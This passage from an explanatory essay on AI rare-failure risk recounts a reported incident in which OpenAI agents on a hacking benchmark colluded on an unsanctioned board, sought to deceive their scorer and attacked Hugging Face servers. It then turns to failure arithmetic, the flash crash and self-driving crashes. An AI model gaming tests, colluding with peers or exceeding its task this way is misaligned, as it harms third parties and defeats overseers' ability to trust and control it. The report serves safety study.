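A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

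OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, to investigate independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of their exercises were unintentionally impossible. Many of the agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat and noticed one another in the process. About 1,200 agents ended up on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

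Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the exercises. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject those answers. Hundreds of agents then tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues. METR concluded that the attack seemed meant mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal solutions. The scorer in OpenAI's setup never made the check that worried them, so the answers they already had would have passed.

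The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined because they expected the board's research on cheating to be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours, more than 90% quickly took part. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do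 that, so the incident is not a pure case of reward hacking.

Training may have encouraged the behaviour. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluation, and says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose during training. It also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report.

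Skill increased the harm in this case. Weaker agents given impossible exercises would have failed and stopped. These agents found one another and together reached goals that METR thought even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

### Are these just bugs?

A sceptical engineer could reply that each of these cases was an ordinary, fixable mistake, such as putting points in the wrong place or failing to check that an exercise was possible. Amodei and colleagues anticipated this reply in 2016 and granted that people could often correct such problems in the simple systems of the time without much harm. For example, an advertising program with a broken feedback loop costs some revenue until its owners replace it.

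OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5 models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) reported that a reward meant to reinforce a "nerdy" personality had inadvertently favoured metaphors about such creatures. The habit was harmless, but it had spread across several versions of the model by the time OpenAI found the cause.

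Amodei and colleagues answered that the mistakes have general causes, which make a correct objective hard to choose even for competent designers. Later evidence mostly supports them. The same kinds of flaw have appeared in a boat race, simulated traffic, reward models and tests of hacking skill, all with different designers. Their suggested remedies have gaps. Capping the total reward, for example, rules out schemes that earn enormous scores but does not stop a robot from closing its eyes. They also proposed planting loopholes as trip wires to reveal agents that exploit them, but admitted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap.

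To fix a flaw, people also have to notice it and act in time. The Next Web reports that OpenAI staff saw in late May that models in testing were escaping to the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI halted the tests on 19 July, after the attack was over, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. The sceptic is right that engineers can repair a particular flaw. The damage before the repair depends on what the system can do and what it can reach, so a boat that circles a lagoon harms nobody even if it does so for months.

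A repair may also remove only the visible part of the problem. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Kai Chen, who runs alignment research at OpenAI, as saying, "It’s not something you can solve overnight." The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigators to check whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. In June, METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it meant OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR could become more worried if later models cheat much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. It warned that the usual tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

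## How does the risk from rare failures grow with deployment?

METR's warning about pre-release tests concerned models that may learn to hide their cheating. Tests also miss failures that are not hidden but rare. If a model fails once in a million uses, a test of a thousand uses will show no failure 99.9% of the time. After release, a model used 100 million times a day reaches a million uses in under 15 minutes.

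A simple formula connects the two situations:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity.

The failure rate is the chance that one use goes wrong, and severity is the average damage when it does. Exposure is how often people use the system and how much authority they give it. The number of uses appears directly in the formula, while extra authority, such as permission to make payments, mostly raises the severity.

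| Failure rate | Uses per day | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | One in about 2.7 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 100 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 billion | 1,000 a day |

The model in the last row is ten times as reliable as the others, but people use it a hundred times as much as the model in the middle row, so it produces ten times as many failures. It also does a hundred times as much useful work, and it may have replaced people who made more mistakes, so a rising number of failures doesn't prove that the public is worse off.

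The formula uses a fixed failure rate, but wider deployment can change that rate. New users bring inputs unlike those in training, and a popular system attracts more attackers, but heavy use also exposes flaws that developers can repair.

Averages can also obscure which errors cause most of the harm. Suppose that one use in 100 causes an error costing a dollar, and one in 10 million causes an error costing a million dollars. The small errors are 100,000 times as common, but they cost an average of one cent per use, while the large ones cost ten cents. A test of 10,000 uses would turn up about 100 small errors and almost certainly no large ones. Makers of self-driving cars face this problem when they try to prove with test miles that a car is safe.

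The error rate of the American Patriot air defence system depends on what one counts as a use. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the 11 targets that Patriot batteries fired at were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that the rate is much lower when measured against the number of chances to make the mistake. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. An official task force estimated that, with 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft. It wrote that with so many encounters, even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

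### Errors over a long task

An agent multiplies exposure within a single task, because one task may take hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of 100-step tasks. At 99.9% per step it completes about 90% of them, and to complete 99% it needs about 99.99% per step.

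Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's time-horizon data roughly fitted a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The time horizon at a success rate p is ln p ÷ ln 0.5 times the horizon at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula gives it a horizon of 19 minutes at an 80% success rate and 51 seconds at 99%. METR's own estimate at 80% was 15 minutes.

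This arithmetic is too pessimistic when an agent can notice and correct its mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports, from transcripts of METR's failed runs, that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. The models still struggled when they got no clear feedback, and silent failures would go uncorrected in those cases.

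Some tasks are not chains of steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) notes that the puzzles it studied often depend on finding one correct mathematical reduction, so extra length does not necessarily add chances to fail.

People seem to do better than the constant-rate model predicts. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. The model would then predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that mixing the results of stronger and weaker workers could produce the same pattern.

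The same ambiguity affects the data on AI. By 2026 Ord had concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that time-horizon curves cannot establish this. If half of all tasks are easy, an agent that fails at 1% of steps in easy tasks and 20% of steps in hard ones would complete 51% of 10-step tasks and 41% of 20-step tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 26% of the 20-step tasks (51% squared). The agent appears to become more reliable as it works because almost all the longer tasks it completes are easy, but its failure rate within each task never changes.

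Zhao proposed running each task twice. If the failure rate within every task is constant, both runs should succeed as often as a single run on a task twice as long. In the example, both runs of a 10-step task succeed 41% of the time. If the failure rate falls during a task, both runs should succeed less often than the single longer run, and if it rises, more often. On an earlier version of METR's data, the test ruled out a steady or falling average rate for all five frontier models. On a newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that carries on, which these data cannot confirm. It is not yet safe to assume that agents become more dependable as a task proceeds.

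### Many copies, one mistake

When many people do a job, their errors mostly happen independently. If 1,000 workers each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, about ten will make one, and more than 30 almost never will. If 1,000 copies of one model replace them, a single condition can trigger the same flaw in every copy. If there is a 1% chance of that each day, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

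The formula gives the same expected harm in both cases if 1,000 simultaneous failures are 1,000 times as bad as one. They may be much worse than that. A hospital group can probably correct ten wrong prescriptions in a day, but it may not have the staff to correct a thousand.

Real systems usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Copies fail together only if they meet the same trigger, and most users ask a chatbot different questions. A developer who finds a flaw can also send the same repair to every copy.

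Dietterich had cited Scharre's fear of a flaw repeated across a robot force. Scharre wrote that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. By comparison, he wrote, weapons might all use the same sensor to find enemy radars, and all mistake friendly or civilian objects for them.

- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. If it hits the wrong thing, the operator can decide not to fire another.
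- The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to come across something it should not hit, but it can hit only one thing.
- A reusable drone that chose its own targets, which was hypothetical in 2016, could carry several missiles and continue until it ran out.

Scharre used the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before people stop it. He accepted that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he worried that a whole fleet could fail at the same time, far from anyone able to intervene.

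### Faster than people can react

The damage a failure can do also depends on speed. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American regulators CFTC and SEC, describes how a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 that afternoon. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when other people traded more.

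High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought some of the contracts at first, then began passing them back and forth. In about 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

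At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the futures had almost recovered. Meanwhile more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had gone through at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

Dietterich had cited a study of this crash when he warned that people cannot check each automated trade. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the futures trades of more than 15,000 accounts on that day and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. The relationship between their holdings and prices did not change significantly as the market fell. The 2014 version of the paper had concluded that high-frequency traders did not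 cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others.

The cause of the crash remains disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. Whatever the cause, the crash got worse within seconds, and trading paused automatically before anyone could have worked out what was wrong.

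### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Measuring each trading program's failure rate would not have predicted the flash crash, because programs that were each working as designed together made it worse. In his book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that accidents of this kind are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody anticipated, and tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves people little time to respond.

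Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Each fault would have been manageable alone. Moisture from a leaky seal reached an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. The reactor shut itself down, but its core stayed hot and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

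Other researchers replied that organisations can do much better than Perrow implied. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had run hazardous operations for years with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup staff and equipment, attention to small errors, and a willingness to let the person who knows most take charge in an emergency. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories. He found enough near misses to favour Perrow, although none had led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

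The theories conflict less than they seem to. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period is true of anything with a failure rate above zero, so we can infer little from it about how long an accident will take to happen. The Berkeley researchers showed that effort can make that time much longer. As an example of the effort required, Scharre describes how NASA brought the known errors in its space shuttle software down to zero by having teams of engineers check about 500,000 lines of code. He thought this process unfeasible for the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines.

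The Berkeley findings may be difficult to apply to AI because they depend on operators who understand their system well and treat small anomalies as warnings. Developers understand learned models much less well, and OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert in June, two weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Loosening the coupling is more practical. The five-second pause did this for the futures market, and requiring agents to wait for approval before irreversible actions would do the same. Scharre noted that regulators can impose such pauses on stock markets, but nobody can impose them in a war.

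### What exposure leaves out

Wider deployment causes more accidents, but it does not by itself make any one of them catastrophic. If a chatbot gives a hundred people a day a bad recipe, it spoils a hundred dinners, and wider use only spoils more dinners. A single failure can become a disaster only if the system controls something dangerous or its failures spread faster than people can contain them.

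The Patriot shootings killed the crew of a British Tornado and an American pilot, but Scharre judged that they did not change the course of the war. He credited the operators, who failed to prevent either shooting but quickly took back control afterwards. The Tornado was shot down because the system mistook it for a missile and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft did not work. Scharre expected these two failures to occur together again, and he thought that a Patriot nobody could switch off might have shot down many more aircraft.

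## Why did self-driving cars become the standard example of rare failures?

People drive a lot and governments count the deaths, so driving is one of the few activities for which we can say how rare a machine's failures would have to be to match human drivers. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a person driving 12,000 miles a year would take over 7,600 years to cover the average distance per death. A year of flawless test-driving is therefore very weak evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver.

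### The long tail on the road

Engineers call an odd driving situation, such as Dietterich's mattress sliding off a lorry, an edge case. Most kinds are so rare that a test car may never meet them, but this "long tail" of rare cases contains so many kinds that together they are common enough to matter.

In workshop slides, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, showed how rare failures undermine road testing by comparing two imaginary cars (Koopman, 2018). Each car has an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average and completes a billion test miles, so its engineers record about 1,000 surprises.

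| | Car with few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles per surprise after engineers fix every kind they met | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The engineers of the second car fix ten times as many problems, but this makes their car only 1% better. Both cars have the same number of surprises in testing, but the second car has fewer repeats. If nearly every surprise is new, there must be many more kinds that the testers haven't seen. The Good–Turing estimate gives the rate of new kinds by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven. For the second car, that is about 990 ÷ 1 billion, or almost one new kind of surprise per million miles.

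Self-driving cars have problems that range from common to rare, and engineers run into the most common ones first. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a new car has 10 kinds of failure that each occur once per 100,000 miles, 100 kinds that each occur once per 10 million miles, and 10,000 kinds that each occur once per 10 billion miles. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each kind as soon as they see it.

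| Test miles so far | Average miles between failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 |
| 1 million | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1.0 million |
| 1 billion | 1.1 million |

Failures would become 11 times rarer over the first million miles and ten times rarer again over the next 99 million. The following 900 million miles would improve the failure rate by only about 9%, even though developers had become no worse at fixing problems.

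Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide because nobody knew the distribution's true shape. The arithmetic also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of failure, but a car that learns to give way to someone pushing a bicycle will probably give way to someone pushing a pram. Koopman accepted that engineers could generalise in this way in his Safe Autonomy blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), but warned that a heavy tail might still defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Fixing problems as they come up still brings progress, though it takes vastly more driving. After 10 billion miles, the invented car would go about 2.7 million miles between failures. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* therefore goes too far in claiming that this approach cannot handle a long tail at all.

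How many rare cases a company must handle depends on the reliability standard it has to meet. Russell Ong, whose employer labels edge-case data for carmakers, told Tech Brew (2026) that executives would be relaxed if the standard were 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. The higher standard allows about one thirty-third as many failures.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

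Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a car would have to drive to show that it is as safe as a person. Suppose that a car has a chance F of causing a death in any given mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence need a distance so long that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

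(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F).

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, which gives

n ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ F = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause an average of three deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths would be evidence that the cars are at least as safe. If the cars caused one death, the same reasoning would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

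Kalra and Paddock did the same for injuries and crashes, and for harder questions.

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no worse than the human rate (assuming no failures in testing) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
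| The car is 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance that the test detects it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Testing gets harder as cars get better, because failures become rarer. One report estimated that it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes 5% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Google's test fleet, the largest public example in the report, had driven 1.3 million miles by then.

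Driverless Future pointed out that the formula should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, which raises the 275 million miles to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that the normal distribution is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the 275 million figure does not use that distribution, and the tests of billions of miles would involve about a hundred deaths each, enough for the approximation to work well. A bigger difficulty is that the human death rate used as the benchmark changes over time. In the United States it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

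Simulations and staged tests on a track can replace some of this driving. The death rate of a car is a sum over situations:

deaths per mile = sum of (how often a situation arises per mile × the chance that the car kills someone in it).

A simulator can send a lorry across a car's path thousands of times in an afternoon, and a test track can stage the same event with real brakes and sensors. These tests measure the chance of a death once the situation has arisen, but engineers need records of real driving to measure how often it arises. The tests also leave out situations that nobody thought to stage. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even after companies had used every such method. They recommended pilot projects, with liability shared between companies, government, insurers and consumers, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

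### Williston, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour hit the side of a lorry that was turning left across the highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

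The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the car gave no warning and did not brake. It found no record that the system had identified the lorry as a moving or stationary object. The car's engineers had designed the automatic brakes for vehicles ahead in the same lane. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found none whose automatic brakes were meant for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, the Tesla's brakes prevented most rear-end crashes but did not respond effectively to a vehicle crossing in front.

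Autopilot's design relied on an attentive driver and on roads without crossing traffic. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was for roads with entry and exit ramps, but the car let the driver use it elsewhere. The car measured the driver's attention by the force of his hands on the wheel. In the 37 minutes he used Autopilot, it detected his hands for 25 seconds in total. It displayed seven warnings, and each time he touched the wheel and let go. In clear daylight, he and the lorry driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way, the car driver's overreliance on automation, and a design that permitted that overreliance.

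Crashes at intersections make up 36% of all crashes, so crossing traffic is a common hazard that manufacturers could identify without a billion test miles. They knew their systems had a gap in handling it and relied on the driver to cover that gap.

NHTSA found no defect, since the systems had performed as designed. Tesla shortened the time that drivers could go without touching the wheel, but still let them use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019 another Tesla drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. NTSB investigators cited Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. Koopman's arithmetic assumes that engineers fix every failure they see, but this one happened again after it was known.

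### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table is based on the NTSB timeline, except for the last row, which comes from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

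| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

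Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. The label also affected the predicted path. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it gave pedestrians away from a crossing no expected destination.

By a rough calculation, the car needed a little over 40 metres to stop from about 45 miles per hour within the braking limits Uber had set. It was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, so it could have stopped in time if it had braked then. When the software first predicted a collision, the car was little more than 20 metres away.

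Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so they had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

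Uber expected the system to fail at times and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to catch the failures, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised the company, which had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings of its operators.

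### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023 a woman in San Francisco crossed against the signal and stopped in the road, blocked by oncoming traffic. A human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

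Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) noted that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from the two reports and judged the car more harshly than the two firms did.

The self-driving car had tracked the woman for over 30 seconds. It predicted that she would clear its lane, and it accelerated towards the crossing while she was still in that lane. The paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that possibility. After the other car hit her, the self-driving car tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the car sent its braking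 command half a second later.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent said the car could not have predicted the accident. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replied that some drivers would have braked on seeing a person stranded in the next lane. He argued that a robotaxi must expect other people to cause emergencies, even if this particular one was rare.

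The dragging is harder to excuse as bad luck. The software misread the impact as a blow to the car's side, and Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a collision, which was supposed to reduce risk. The car began pulling over one-twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds, but it was already moving. It stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have gone 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

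Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a system needs to detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation. Cruise's car had a safe response for emergencies, but it worked only if the software had identified the emergency correctly. The car would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed where it was until a person had looked at the video.

### The forecasts of 2016

In August 2016 Ford said it intended to have fully driverless cars in commercial ride services by 2021. Two months later Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened on schedule.

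Brooks, who saw no path to large-scale use, was also too confident. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, launched a driverless service in 2020 and had thousands of cars in American cities by mid-2025, according to AutoTrader.ca's *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). Driverless cars arrived late and in few places, as one would expect from the long-tail argument, but the long tail was not the only cause of delay. Cruise lost its driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash, and the state said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

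A 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM, published shortly after California let Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock across San Francisco, said that snow and rain had become less of a problem but that edge cases had "by no means gone away". Koopman has since placed some hope in human remote assistance, which *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls the "unlikely hero", provided that companies get serious about how well it works. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, getting serious would have to include keeping the car still until the remote assistant has seen what happened.

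### How far the comparison goes

The developers of any widely used system can ask whether its latest failures repeat earlier ones or are almost all different. They can fix a chatbot's hundred most common errors without learning much about the rest. The arithmetic leaves out human supervision, which was a factor in the Williston and Tempe crashes. The companies knew about the limitation and relied on a person to cover for it, but did not make sure that the person was watching.

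Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Road deaths per mile give cars an imperfect human baseline (by one estimate, 60% of crashes go unreported). Nobody has an equivalent count for AI assistants that manage people's email, because there is no agreed unit like the mile and no record of how often human assistants make serious mistakes. Driving is also a bounded task. Uber's software would start only on routes the company had already mapped, while users can ask a general-purpose chatbot for anything.

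Roads have regulators and investigators, though they are not always effective. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that a self-driving vehicle committee in Arizona met only twice before the Tempe crash, and that state officials had collected no safety information from the companies. The NTSB needed Tesla's own software to read the Williston data, but it could investigate without an invitation and publish what it found. California could take Cruise's cars off the road. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's invitation to examine the attack on Hugging Face.

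IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* contrasts language models, which may give you nonsense, with self-driving cars, which can kill you. That was a fair description of chatbots that only produced text, but not of agents. But agents, unlike cars, can usually wait for a person's approval, because few of their tasks have to be finished within a second.

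## What has driverless service at scale shown about rare failures?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's own figures. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Waymo's total included 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. NetChoice, an industry lobby group, reported that in 2026 the service operated in 11 American cities and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as two years earlier. That is enough driving to compare the cars with human drivers and to see which failures remain.

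### Fewer crashes than people

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Kind of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
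| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Chance adds the most uncertainty to estimates for the rarest crashes. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious crashes could be from 85% to 99%. For injuries of any kind, the same calculation gives 79% to 85%. Neither range accounts for errors in the estimate for human drivers.

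The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provided an outside check in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the 736 crashes to the police.

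That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%), and they hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did.

Many of the remaining crashes are other people's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. When the Waymo car contributed to a crash, it was nearly always by being too cautious. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not approved to use, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles drove round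 it. A fifth collided with a pickup truck while trying to do the same, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two of the people in the truck complained of back pain.

### How the human benchmark works

Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so Waymo has to estimate how often they crash. It starts with police records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways because nearly all its miles were on ordinary streets. It then adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and correcting for this raises the human rate by nearly half (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Crashes are also more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there.

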